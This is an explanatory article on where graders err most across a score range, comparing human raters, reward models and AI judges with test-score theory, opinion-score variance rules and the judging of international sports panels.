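# Where in the score range graders err most: human raters, reward models and AI judges

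## What it means to err more at one part of a score range

Examiners score essays for quality, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) score the text their models produce, sometimes with human raters and often with other models. All of these graders make errors, and the size of their errors usually varies across the score range. For example, one grader might score average work reliably but misjudge the weakest work, while another might separate bad work from good but rank the good work almost at random.

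The location of the errors matters because people often act on only part of the score range. A university admits the applicants with high marks. An AI developer has a model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, or trains the model to write more answers like it. Both need to know how far to trust a high score, and average accuracy over the whole scale is a poor guide to that.

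### What the three kinds of grader produce

Human raters usually mark work on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, using a written description of what each level requires. They can also compare two pieces of work and pick the better one.

A reward model learns from such comparisons. It is a model that gives each output a number, and its training data consist of prompts, each with a response that someone preferred and a response that the same person rejected. The usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response wins:

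$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the score. Training adjusts $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute value. We can call a reward model's scores too high only after fitting them to an outside scale. The comparisons can also mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

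An AI judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to grade, often against a written rubric. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) covers judges that score each answer separately, compare two answers, or rank a whole list. Researchers can convert all three kinds of output into pairwise preferences to compare judges that work differently, but this discards the size of the scores.

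### True quality and its substitute

True quality is what the grader is trying to measure. Nobody can observe it directly in an essay or a piece of advice, so researchers use a reference score instead, such as an expert's label, the median of a panel's scores, or a checked answer. They measure error as the difference between the reference score and the assigned score, which is the score the grader under study gave.

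This works well when the reference is much more accurate than the grader. Meteorologists, who developed much of the theory of checking forecasts against outcomes, often have such a reference. Their guide *Forecast verification* acknowledges that they mostly ignore errors in the observations, and that this is acceptable when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecast.

With essays, there may be no reliable human mark to measure error against. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five people marked the same sets of short physics essays. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When markers agree this little, an AI judge's disagreement with one of them doesn't show that the judge is wrong.

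A claim that a grader errs most at the top of the scale is always relative to a particular reference, even when that reference is a consistent panel. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with those of two human panels. The average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were consistently rating something else rather than guessing.

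### Bias and spread

Two graders can be equally inaccurate in quite different ways. Take all the work of some true quality $q$ and look at the scores it receives. Their average may lie above or below $q$, and that distance is the bias, $b(q)$. The scores also vary among themselves, and their variance, $v(q)$, measures the spread. Together the two make up the average squared error at that level of quality:

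$$E[(s-q)^2 \mid q] = b(q)^2 + v(q)$$

where $s$ is the assigned score. A grader's error shape is the way bias and spread change as $q$ moves from the bottom of the scale to the top. A grader with a constant negative bias is severe everywhere, and one with a constant positive bias is lenient.

Bias and spread also need different remedies. Averaging several independent gradings reduces spread but doesn't remove a bias they share. Recalibration uses a fitted curve to convert assigned scores so that they match reference scores on average. This corrects bias but can't recover information lost to random errors. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five AI judges with a human expert on 302 responses. One judge, Grok 4.3, scored some items well above the expert and others well below, and its errors cancelled to a small positive average, so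 a simple correction would do little. Even the most accurate of the five, GPT-5.4, missed the expert's score by 10.21 percentage points on average, although its signed average error was only −1.12.

### Two ways to sort the same errors

Suppose a researcher has a table of assigned scores and reference scores and wants to know where on the scale the grader does worst. The rows can go into groups by reference score or by assigned score. Grouping by reference score shows how the grader treats good work. Grouping by assigned score shows how good the work with a given score is. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, set out the two as different ways of splitting one joint distribution:

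$$p(s,q) = p(s \mid q)\,p(q) = p(q \mid s)\,p(s)$$

Each conditional distribution leaves out some information. *Common Verification Methods* (Stanski et al., 1989) uses a set of 701 temperature forecasts for Atlantic Canada that missed several days of extreme cold. Lowering every forecast by 10 degrees would have caught all but one of those days. The change looks like pure improvement when the data are sorted by observed temperature. Only sorting by forecast shows that it would also have produced many extreme-cold forecasts for days that turned out milder.

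*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, July 2026) shows how far the two can diverge on real grades. Gayed further trained Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), on 480 graded essays, then used it to score 12,100 other essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. At least two trained raters at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the test, had scored each essay from 1 to 5. The public data include only the resulting band: low (1.0–2.0), medium (2.5–3.5) or high (4.0–5.0). Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands. The counts are Gayed's, and the percentages in the bottom row are calculated from them.

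| Reference band (ETS) | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Total | Correct, by reference band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 766 | 562 | 2 | 1,330 | 57.6% |
| Medium | 268 | 5,579 | 721 | 6,568 | 84.9% |
| High | 0 | 1,134 | 3,068 | 4,202 | 73.0% |
| Total | 1,034 | 7,275 | 3,791 | 12,100 | |
| Correct, by assigned band | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.9% | | 77.8% overall |

When essays are grouped by reference band, the model is most accurate on the medium band and least accurate on the low band, with a gap of 27 points. When they are grouped by the band the model assigned, it is most accurate on the high band and again least accurate on the low band, but the gap is 7 points.

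Both calculations start with the number of essays the model correctly placed in a band. Accuracy by reference band divides that number by how many essays belong in the band, and accuracy by assigned band divides it by how many the model put there. The model correctly placed 57.6% of the 1,330 essays that belong in the low band, and these make up 74.1% of the 1,034 it put there. It put fewer essays in the low band than belonged there, so the ones it did put there were mostly correct. It put too many in the medium band, 7,275 when only 6,568 belonged, and these included low and high essays. Gayed describes this as compression toward the middle of the scale, a bias usually called central tendency.

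Uneven accuracy in the table does not prove that the underlying errors are uneven. The percentages count correct placements, and a placement can be wrong because of either bias or spread. Gayed found that within every band the model scored essays by writers from European-language backgrounds 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than essays by writers from East Asian ones. This gap was roughly the same size at every level, yet it made accuracy depend heavily on the level. The model correctly placed 74.0% of low essays and 57.7% of high ones by Korean speakers, compared with 46.0% and 79.3% by French speakers. A grader that gives lower scores will tend to place more weak essays correctly and fewer strong ones.

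Errors may also come from the reference scores. The worst errors in the table are on the two essays that ETS rated low and the model rated high. Gayed read both and found fluent, organized writing that breaks off mid-sentence. The raters may have seen something that the stored text lacks, or their scores may be wrong.

### Why high scores call for sorting by assigned score

Someone who accepts only the essays that the model scored high gets 3,791 essays, of which 723, or 19%, did not deserve a high score. The model also gave lower scores to 1,134 of the 4,202 essays that deserved a high one. Those errors are unfair to the writers, but they don't lower the quality of the accepted group. For anyone who acts on high scores, the errors to count are therefore those in the last column of the model's scores.

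That 19% depends on the share of high essays in the group as well as on the model. Suppose the model kept the same percentages in each row but graded a weaker group, with 10% high essays, 60% medium and 30% low. Only about 52% of its high scores would then be correct, because nearly as many of them would go to medium essays as to high ones. A developer who takes an error rate from a balanced test set and applies it where excellent outputs are rare will trust high scores too much.

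By the same arithmetic, a judge with fixed error rates can overstate a weak model's accuracy and understate a strong model's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If a weak model gets 10 answers in 100 right, this judge passes 9 of them and 27 wrong ones, so it reports 36% accuracy and three quarters of its passes are mistakes. If a strong model gets 90 right, the judge passes 81 of them and 3 wrong ones, so it reports 84%.

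On a continuous scale, spread alone is enough to make high scores too high. Let true quality follow a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, and let a grader add random normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 5. This grader has no bias at any level of quality. Yet the expected quality of work with score $s$ is

$$E[q \mid s] = 60 + \frac{10^2}{10^2+5^2}(s-60) = 60 + 0.8\,(s-60)$$

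and work that scores 85 has an average quality of 80. Some of it really is that good, and more of it is slightly weaker work with a lucky error, because slightly weaker work is more common. The larger the errors, the larger the gap: with a standard deviation of 10 the average falls to 72.5.

Recalibration can close this gap by turning every 85 into an 80. But then work whose true quality is 85 receives 80 on average, so the grader appears to undervalue excellent work when a researcher sorts by true quality. As long as any spread remains in this example, no rescaling can make the average error flat across the range both when sorted by true quality and when sorted by the score given. Two studies of one grader could therefore report opposite errors at the top of the range and both be right, so such a finding means little unless the reader knows how the researchers sorted the errors.

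### Errors in a score and errors in a ranking

Some uses of grades require accurate scores, such as applying a fixed pass mark to an exam or reporting what share of a company chatbot's answers are acceptable. Others require only the correct order, such as best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scored of n outputs. A grader can meet either requirement while failing the other.

Yeadon and colleagues illustrate the difference with five essays whose reference marks are 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order matches the average and variance exactly but reverses the ranking. Their experiment on real physics essays produced a similar result. They averaged the marks of five AI models, which at first missed the human average by 13.42 marks out of 100. After the models saw sample essays with their marks, the error fell to 3.16, less than half the typical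 difference between two human markers. But the rank correlation with the human average was 0.088 before and 0.034 after, neither distinguishable from zero. The models had evidently learned what marks are typical. It is hard to say whether they could have ranked the essays any better, because the human markers agreed so little on the order.

On short physics questions, by contrast, giving the models a deliberately false solution to mark against raised their average error from 0.127 to 0.316 of the available marks but lowered the rank correlation only from 0.849 to 0.772. The models marked far too harshly but still placed most good answers above most bad ones.

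Recalibration repairs the first kind of failure and leaves the ranking unchanged. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that the output with the highest score keeps the highest score after conversion by a strictly increasing curve. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), 14 of 17 recalibration methods significantly reduced an AI judge's error, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. A curve with flat stretches can lose information by creating ties. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), fitting a severe AI jury's scores to those of an expert panel removed the average offset, but it pushed the scores up against a fixed maximum of 5 and compressed their range.

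Bias therefore doesn't harm a ranking as long as it depends only on quality and better work still scores higher on average. A bias that depends on something else reorders the work. The language effect in the TOEFL study may be of this kind. If so, two equally good essays can receive different scores, and applying a single curve to all the scores won't correct this. But the three bands are coarse, and Gayed could not rule out that essays within a band differed in quality between language groups.

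Spread in a grader's errors also puts work in the wrong order, and does so more often when the grader scores different levels of quality close together. If two essays get average scores of 80 and 75, each with independent normal errors of standard deviation 5, the worse essay scores higher about 24% of the time. If the averages are instead 80 and 78 and the random errors stay as large, this rises to about 39%. Ranking errors are therefore more common where scores bunch, unless the random errors shrink in proportion.

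### What the common measures leave out

Researchers seldom publish a full error shape. They publish one or two summary numbers, usually including the mean absolute error (MAE), which *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports for AI judges alongside the signed bias:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|s_i - q_i|, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - q_i)$$

Positive and negative errors cancel in the signed figure. Stanski and colleagues give two sets of ten temperature forecasts with the same bias of 0.8 degrees, although the mean absolute error (MAE) is 2.8 degrees in one and 6.4 in the other. MAE avoids this but loses the direction of the errors, and a grader that overrates poor work can have the same MAE as one that overrates excellent work. Both figures also give the most weight to the part of the scale that most of the sample comes from. More than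 half of the TOEFL essays were medium, so the overall accuracy of 77.8% mostly reflects accuracy on those essays.

MAE may be low only because the items were much alike. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the average scores of six AI judges with those of twelve people on a scale from 0 to 5. The average error was 8.5% of the scale on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions to chatbots, and 10.2% on STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are. The judges did better on MT-Bench by that measure, but they did worse on it by the intraclass correlation, which compares disagreement with how much the items really differ. It was 0.517 for MT-Bench and 0.905 for STS-B.

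Correlation misses different errors. The ordinary (Pearson) coefficient does not change when a grader adds a constant to every score or multiplies every score by the same positive number. Spearman's coefficient uses only ranks, so it does not change under any distortion that keeps the scores in the same order. A grader can therefore be extremely severe and still score 1 on both. Each coefficient also covers the whole sample at once, so a grader can get a high value almost entirely by separating terrible work from decent work, even with no ability to rank the best work.

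Pairwise accuracy, the standard measure for reward models, is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives half credit for ties, so guessing yields 50%. Figures from different tests are not always comparable. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25%.

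Pairwise accuracy gives every pair equal weight, whether both answers are terrible or both are excellent, and counts a narrow miss the same as a large one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares a standard reward model with one trained on graded strengths of preference. The second model got 282 pairs wrong, down from 433, and the average margin by which the wrong response won fell from 3.827 to 0.501. Part of the drop in margin could reflect a narrower range of scores overall, but a count of wrong pairs would not show that drop at all.

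*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much the location of errors can matter. Its simulated judges all agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. At one extreme, the errors were spread evenly over all pairs, and at the other, they all fell on pairs far apart in quality. The more a judge's errors fell on far-apart pairs, the worse it recovered the true ranking, even though it did better on close pairs. Tests on real texts pointed the same way. These measured how consistently a judge chose the same text when the order of the pair was swapped. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on far-apart pairs had a correlation of 0.897 with the accuracy of the judge's ranking. For close pairs the correlation was 0.245, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero in a sample that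 small.

Brocai and Becker conclude that researchers should worry less about close pairs. That is sound advice for ranking a broad mix of work, where gross errors distort the ranking most. It does not apply to choosing among several good answers, where every pair is close. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder.

Researchers can address this by reporting bias, spread and ranking accuracy separately for each part of the scale, and by saying whether reference scores or assigned scores define the parts. Each part then has a smaller sample. For example, Gayed's 12,100 essays include only 15 by German speakers that ETS rated low, so the model's 20.0% accuracy on that group means it got three essays right.

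## How the ends of a scale limit the spread of scores

A scale with a fixed top and bottom leaves little room for scores to vary near its ends. If an essay averages 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, every marker must have given it a 5, because no higher mark exists to offset a lower one. An essay that averages 3 may have received only 3s, or equal numbers of 1s and 5s. *QoE beyond the MOS* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about people's ratings of speech, video and web services, where an average of 3 can hide a large group of dissatisfied users.

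A short calculation gives the limit at every point on the scale. For any mark $s$ from 1 to 5, the product $(s-1)(5-s)$ is zero or positive. Averaging it over all the marks for one essay, with mean $x$ and variance $v$, gives

$$(x-1)(5-x) - v \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le (x-1)(5-x)$$

On a 1-to-5 scale, the variance of a panel's scores can reach 4 at a mean of 3, but only 1.75 at a mean of 4.5 and 0 at a mean of 5. Only a panel that splits between 1s and 5s reaches the limit. Whole-number marks also impose a minimum, as Pieper and Voran (2026) explain in *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances*. Raters who average 4.5 cannot all give the same mark, and their variance is lowest, at 0.25, when half give 4 and half give 5.

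How widely scores can spread depends on the average assigned score, which may differ from true quality. If severe markers give excellent essays an average of 4, those marks can still vary widely. For work that deserves full marks, a grader can avoid bias only by giving full marks every time, because any error must be downward. Random errors therefore bias scores downward at the top of a bounded scale and upward at the bottom.

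### The rule for opinion scores

Engineers who test video and audio equipment ask people to rate clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), then average the votes for each clip. In 2011 Hoßfeld, Schatz and Egger proposed that the variance of the votes follows a scaled-down copy of the maximum:

$$v(x) = a(-x^2+6x-5) = a(x-1)(5-x)$$

Here $x$ is the mean rating of a clip, and $a$ is a single number fitted to the whole experiment. The variance is $4a$ at a mean of 3 and $1.75a$ at a mean of 4.5. The standard deviation is therefore about a third smaller at 4.5 than at 3, whatever the value of $a$.

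$a$ runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when votes are as divided as the scale allows. *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* (2022) treats it as a measure of an experiment's precision because it accounts for how much votes can vary at each mean. It can't measure precision for yes-or-no ratings, because the mean then determines the variance, and *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (2016) derives a value of exactly 1 for every experiment.

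In *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026), Pieper and Voran report that the median value of $a$ was 0.24 across 28 sets of results in the 2011 paper. A simple model gives almost the same number. Suppose a clip has true quality $y$, and each person's vote is 1 plus the number of heads in four tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $(y-1)/4$. The votes then average $y$, and their variance is

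$$4 \cdot \frac{y-1}{4} \cdot \frac{5-y}{4} = 0.25\,(y-1)(5-y)$$

Real votes usually vary a little less than the model predicts. The average variance was below the prediction in 17 of the 18 experiments that Pieper and Voran examined. They suggest that people save the extreme ratings for extreme clips, and so rarely give a 1 or a 5 to a middling one.

The rule is only approximate, and it is least reliable near the ends. In one set of speech recordings with unusually little disagreement, the best-fitting $a$ was 0.145. At a mean of 4.9 the rule then predicts a variance of 0.057. But nine 5s and one 4 already have a variance of 0.09, and no other whole-number votes with that mean have less. Pieper and Voran show that the rule predicts an impossibly small variance somewhere on the scale whenever $a$ is below 0.25, as it was in 15 of the 16 datasets they fitted. They therefore let the multiplier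 change along the scale:

$$v(x) = (x-1)(5-x)\big(w_0 + w_1(x-3)^2\big)$$

For the speech recordings, the fitted values are $w_0=0.130$ and $w_1=0.030$. With these values, disagreement shrinks towards the ends of the scale, but more slowly than the original rule predicts. The variance falls by about a third, from 0.52 at a mean of 3 to 0.35 at a mean of 4.5, while under the original rule it would fall by more than half.

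The shrinkage also affects reference scores, since researchers often use a panel's average as the reference. The variance of an average of $n$ independent votes is $v/n$. With four raters and $a=0.25$, the average has a standard error of 0.50 at a true quality of 3 and 0.33 at 4.5. A grader that always gave the true quality would appear to err most in the middle of the scale, even though all of the error came from the panel.

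Standard confidence intervals can also extend past the ends of the scale. If nine people give a 5 and one gives a 4, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 4.67 to 5.13, even though the scale stops at 5. *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, 2018) advises against cutting such an interval off at 5. It recommends intervals based on the binomial distribution, which stay within the scale.

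### Test scores

Marks on a test of right-or-wrong questions follow a similar pattern. Testing organizations have often summarized a test's random error in one figure, the standard error of measurement. It is usually calculated by multiplying the standard deviation of the marks by $\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is the test's reliability, meaning the correlation between marks on two equivalent versions. Mollenkopf (1949), in *Variation of the Standard Error of Measurement*, found that the error was the same at every mark only if the distribution of marks was symmetrical and as peaked as a normal distribution.

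The conditional standard error of measurement can vary along the score scale. *A Comparison of Three Methods for Computing Scale Score Conditional Standard Errors* (Woodruff, Traynor and colleagues, 2013) defines it as the standard deviation of the scores one examinee would get on repeated equivalent tests if their true score stayed the same. It measures only spread, so a test with a small conditional standard error can still be biased.

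Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, derived this error from the chance of answering each question correctly. Suppose a test has $L$ equally hard questions, and a student answers each correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The number of correct answers then has a binomial distribution with mean $Lp$ and standard error

$$SE_{\text{raw}} = \sqrt{Lp(1-p)}$$

On a test of 30 questions, the standard deviation of a student's score is 2.74 marks if the student has a 50% chance of getting each question right, 1.64 marks if the chance is 90%, and zero if it is 100%. The coin-tossing model of opinion scores is the same model with four questions instead of 30.

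If the questions differ in difficulty, each contributes its own $p(1-p)$. The total error is then somewhat smaller for a student with the same expected mark, but the general pattern holds. In *Tests of the Same Length Do Have the Same Standard Error* (1958), Lord took 50 tests with average marks between 35% and 65% of the maximum and found a correlation of 0.996 between their standard errors and the square root of the number of questions. The formula predicts such a close relation because $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ changes little in the middle of the range, falling only from 0.50 at $p=0.5$ to 0.48 at $p=0.35$.

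Lord's theory assumes that students can't guess the right answer. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a student who knows nothing has a 25% chance of getting each question right, so their score on 30 questions has an error of 2.37 marks. The spread therefore stays large at the bottom of the ability range and shrinks mainly at the top. Partial credit also complicates the pattern. Ban and Lee (2007), in *Defining a Score Scale in Relation to Measurement Error*, studied four Korean national tests that combined multiple-choice questions with written answers. Errors were generally largest in the middle and smaller at both ends, but the curves were lopsided and somewhat irregular. Earlier studies of tests with only partial-credit questions had sometimes found several peaks in the error curve.

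### The same errors on an ability scale

A mark out of 30 depends on the test as well as the student, who would get a higher mark on an easier test. Item-response theory instead places students on a scale of ability that has no top or bottom. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the student's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

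$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta-b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The last expression is the logit of $p$, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and ability is measured in logits. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A 50% chance corresponds to 0 logits and a 90% chance to 2.2, while certainty would require infinite ability. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve, so a reward model's scores have no built-in maximum either.

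Converting the error in marks into an error in ability requires one more quantity, the number of marks a student gains per extra logit. As ability rises, $p$ rises at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the expected mark $Lp$ rises by $Lp(1-p)$ marks per logit. Dividing the error in marks by this rate gives

$$SE_{\text{ability}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{Lp(1-p)}}{Lp(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{Lp(1-p)}}$$

One error is the reciprocal of the other, so wherever the error in marks is smallest, the error in ability is largest. For 30 equally hard questions the figures are:

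| Correct answers | Error in marks | Marks gained per logit | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.74 | 7.50 | 0.37 |
| 27 | 1.64 | 2.70 | 0.61 |
| 29 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

A perfect mark shows that the student is too good for the test but not by how much, so its standard error under the Rasch model is infinite. According to *Standard Errors and Reliabilities*, a note on the model, testers usually replace this with the error for a slightly lower mark because an infinite error is of no practical use. Subtracting 0.3 of a mark gives an error of about 1.8 logits.

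Lord had described the same reversal, using a slightly different curve, and warned against treating the error in marks as a measure of how well a test distinguishes people. He gave the example of two groups of very weak students, one three standard deviations below average and the other five. If they average 0.31 and 0.30 correct answers, the test can barely distinguish them, however little their marks vary. Lord therefore divided the rate at which marks rise with ability by the error in marks. For equally hard questions, the reciprocal of this ratio is the standard error of the ability estimate.

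The same thing happens among strong students. Two students with a 50% and a 62% chance of answering each of the 30 questions correctly are about half a logit apart. Their expected marks differ by 3.6, and the random error in that difference has a standard deviation of 3.8. Two students with chances of 90% and 94% are also about half a logit apart, but their expected marks differ by only 1.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The gap has fallen by two thirds and the random error by almost half, so the test separates the stronger pair less reliably.

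Harder questions would help distinguish between the best candidates. For a test to award one scholarship among 100 candidates, Lord recommended questions that the two best would each answer correctly about half the time, even if hardly anyone else could answer them. Thirty such questions measure the best candidates' ability as precisely as about 83 questions that they answer correctly 90% of the time.

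Lord added that ranking accuracy also depends on how far apart the candidates are. If a few excellent candidates differ widely in ability, even an imprecise test may put them in the right order, while a more precise test may fail to rank many average candidates of nearly equal ability. A larger error in estimating ability at the top therefore doesn't by itself prove that the ranking is least accurate there.

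### What the choice of scale changes

Both error shapes come from the same answers to the same questions, and a different scale would give a different shape. Woodruff and colleagues use a general approximation in which the error in a converted score equals the error in the original score multiplied by the slope of the conversion at that point. So a conversion that stretches part of the scale enlarges the errors there.

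Converting scores with a suitable nonlinear function can make the error nearly constant. The share of correct answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/L}$, and the function $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ has a slope of $1/\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)$. The standard error of the converted score is approximately their product, $1/(2\sqrt{L})$, which doesn't depend on $p$. Ban and Lee applied a conversion of this kind to the Korean tests, aiming for an error of 2 points on a new scale from 0 to 40. The errors were roughly level over most of the range but fell among the highest scores, because the conversion had pushed some scores above 40 and Ban and Lee had lowered them to 40.

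None of these conversions changes how well the test separates two students of similar ability, because the slope multiplies the gap between their scores and the random error by the same factor. A study that reports only the size of errors must therefore specify its scale. Lee, Harris and colleagues (2026) estimate conditional errors separately for raw marks, converted scores and proficiency levels. Comparing an AI judge that grades from 1 to 5 with a reward model, whose scores have no fixed ends, requires the same care.

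Close agreement near the top of a bounded scale may mean that graders judge excellent work accurately, or only that the scale leaves them little room to disagree. Comparing the observed variance with the variance the scale allows at that average helps to tell which. Suppose a panel's votes have a variance of 1.00 for clips that average 3 and 0.44 for clips that average 4.5. Both figures correspond to $a=0.25$, so the smaller variance is not evidence that the panel judges the better clips more precisely. A variance of 0.30 at 4.5 would correspond to $a=0.17$, and under that rule the ends of the scale alone would not explain the drop. The same check is useful for sports panels, whose judges often agree most closely on the best performances.

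Even a low value of $a$ can have causes other than accuracy. Hoßfeld and colleagues simulated raters who voted only 2, 3 or 4, at random, with probabilities that depended on the clip. Fitting the rule to these votes gave $a=0.084$, lower than in any of Pieper and Voran's 16 datasets, because the raters used a narrower range. Likewise, an AI judge that gives every good answer a 5 will agree with itself perfectly when it grades them again, but nobody can tell from its scores which answer is best.

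## Where panels of human judges disagree

International sports competitions show how disagreement between judges changes with the quality of a performance, because several judges mark each one independently. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, analyzed about 713,000 marks from eight sports: artistic swimming, diving, dressage, figure skating, freestyle skiing, freestyle snowboarding, gymnastics and ski jumping. The largest sets were 133,777 marks for 19,111 dives and 228,420 marks for 5,076 figure skating performances. Seven judges marked each dive, and nine judges each scored several components of each skating performance.

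Heiniger and Mercier used the median of the panel's marks as the reference score. They subtracted it from each judge's mark, grouped the differences by median, and calculated the standard deviation in each group. Then they fitted a quadratic curve to show how disagreement changes from the worst performances to the best. This method measures spread within the panel, so it can't detect a bias that all the judges share, which would shift the median too. It also understates the spread in small panels. With three judges, one difference is always zero because the median is that judge's own mark.

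In every sport except dressage, judges disagreed most about mediocre performances and less as quality rose towards perfection. Disagreement at the bottom of the scale depended on the sport. Judges agree that a dive that ends in a splash or a snowboard run with a fall deserves very low marks, so in these sports the curve of disagreement against quality is an arch, high in the middle and low at both ends. International gymnasts and artistic swimmers rarely score in the lower half of the scale, so the curves for their sports lack the left side of the arch.

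Aerials, the freestyle skiing event in the data, shows both patterns within one sport. Judges give separate marks for air, form and landing. Skiers often fall when they land, so the landing marks cover the whole range, and disagreement about them forms a clear arch. A fall doesn't affect the other two marks, which are rarely low, and their curves look more like those for gymnastics. The contrast between diving and gymnastics can therefore arise because complete failures are more common in diving, even without differences in judges or rules.

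### Few faults or little room

Heiniger and Mercier attribute the arch to how much there is to judge. Judges have fewer chances to differ on an excellent routine, which contains few faults to deduct, or on a failed one, which contains few elements to assess. A simpler explanation is that marks have less room to vary near the ends of a bounded scale. The two explanations can't be separated using the aerials data, because a failed landing both leaves little to assess and puts the marks close to zero.

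The shape of the curve near the top can't decide either. Suppose a gymnast makes $k$ faults, each costing $d$ marks, and each judge notices any given fault with probability $p$, independently of the other faults. The average mark $m$ out of 10 and the variance $v$ are then

$$m = 10 - dkp, \qquad v = d^2kp(1-p) = d(1-p)(10-m)$$

The variance falls linearly to zero as the average mark $m$ approaches 10. If it were instead a fixed share $a$ of the maximum variance the scale allows, it would be $a\,m(10-m)$, which is also nearly linear close to 10. In an earlier *Judging the Judges* paper, on gymnastics alone, Mercier and Heiniger (2018) found that the variance fell almost linearly as the median mark rose, although it stayed above zero for the best routines.

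The amount of disagreement is more informative. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) gives fitted standard deviations for men's artistic gymnastics. The last two columns below are calculated from the formulas above, both set to match the fitted value at 7.0.

| Panel median | Fitted standard deviation | Predicted from the scale's limit | Predicted from counting faults |
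|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 8.0 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 9.0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 9.5 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

As marks approach 10, disagreement among judges falls faster than the scale's limit predicts. At a median mark of 9.5, the maximum is more than five standard deviations away, and the data contain no marks close to 10, so the limit can't have forced these marks together. Judges agree more near the top because a 10 stands for a routine without faults, and a routine close to that standard gives them little to disagree about.

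A model based on counting faults comes closer to the fitted values but still predicts too much disagreement at the top of the score range. Judges' caution may explain part of the remaining gap. Heiniger and Mercier assume that judges try not to stand out, since officials immediately notice a mark far from the panel's. If judges try harder to avoid standing out when they mark the best gymnasts, they will agree more closely on those marks without judging any more accurately.

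The smaller spread should help judges rank the best routines. If errors are independent and normally distributed with the fitted size, a single judge would reverse two routines that are 0.2 marks apart about 32% of the time around 7.0 and about 6% of the time around 9.5. That advantage disappears if the best competitors are closer together. Mercier and Heiniger found that judges were more accurate on the vault than on the pommel horse, but that vaulters were no easier to rank, because many perform the same jumps about equally well.

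### The dressage exception

In dressage, a horse and rider perform movements such as pirouettes while five or seven judges watch from different positions around the arena. Heiniger and Mercier found that these judges agreed most about average performances and disagreed more as quality rose or fell. The increase at lower quality also occurs in gymnastics and probably has the same cause, since no dressage performance had a median score below 45 on a scale that starts at 0.

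The pattern was weaker in freestyle events set to music, where the fitted curve explained only 24% of the variation, compared with 98% in artistic gymnastics. In the freestyle events, disagreement fell again for a few exceptional performances. Heiniger and Mercier suggest that this may be because an almost perfect median requires at least half the marks to be almost perfect too. Dressage marks have a maximum, as marks in the other sports do, but apart from these few performances it didn't lead judges to agree about the best work.

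The simplest explanation, according to Heiniger and Mercier, is that dressage judges don't share a standard for what makes a performance better than average. The guidelines may be vague, or judges may be unable or unwilling to apply them objectively. The pattern appeared at every level of competition in the data and at every judging position, so a bad view from one position can't explain it. Judges on different sides of the arena may still see different faults, though. The company Global Dressage Analytics observed that judges also disagreed about individual movements, such as what a 9.0 pirouette looks like, and such disagreements add up over a whole performance.

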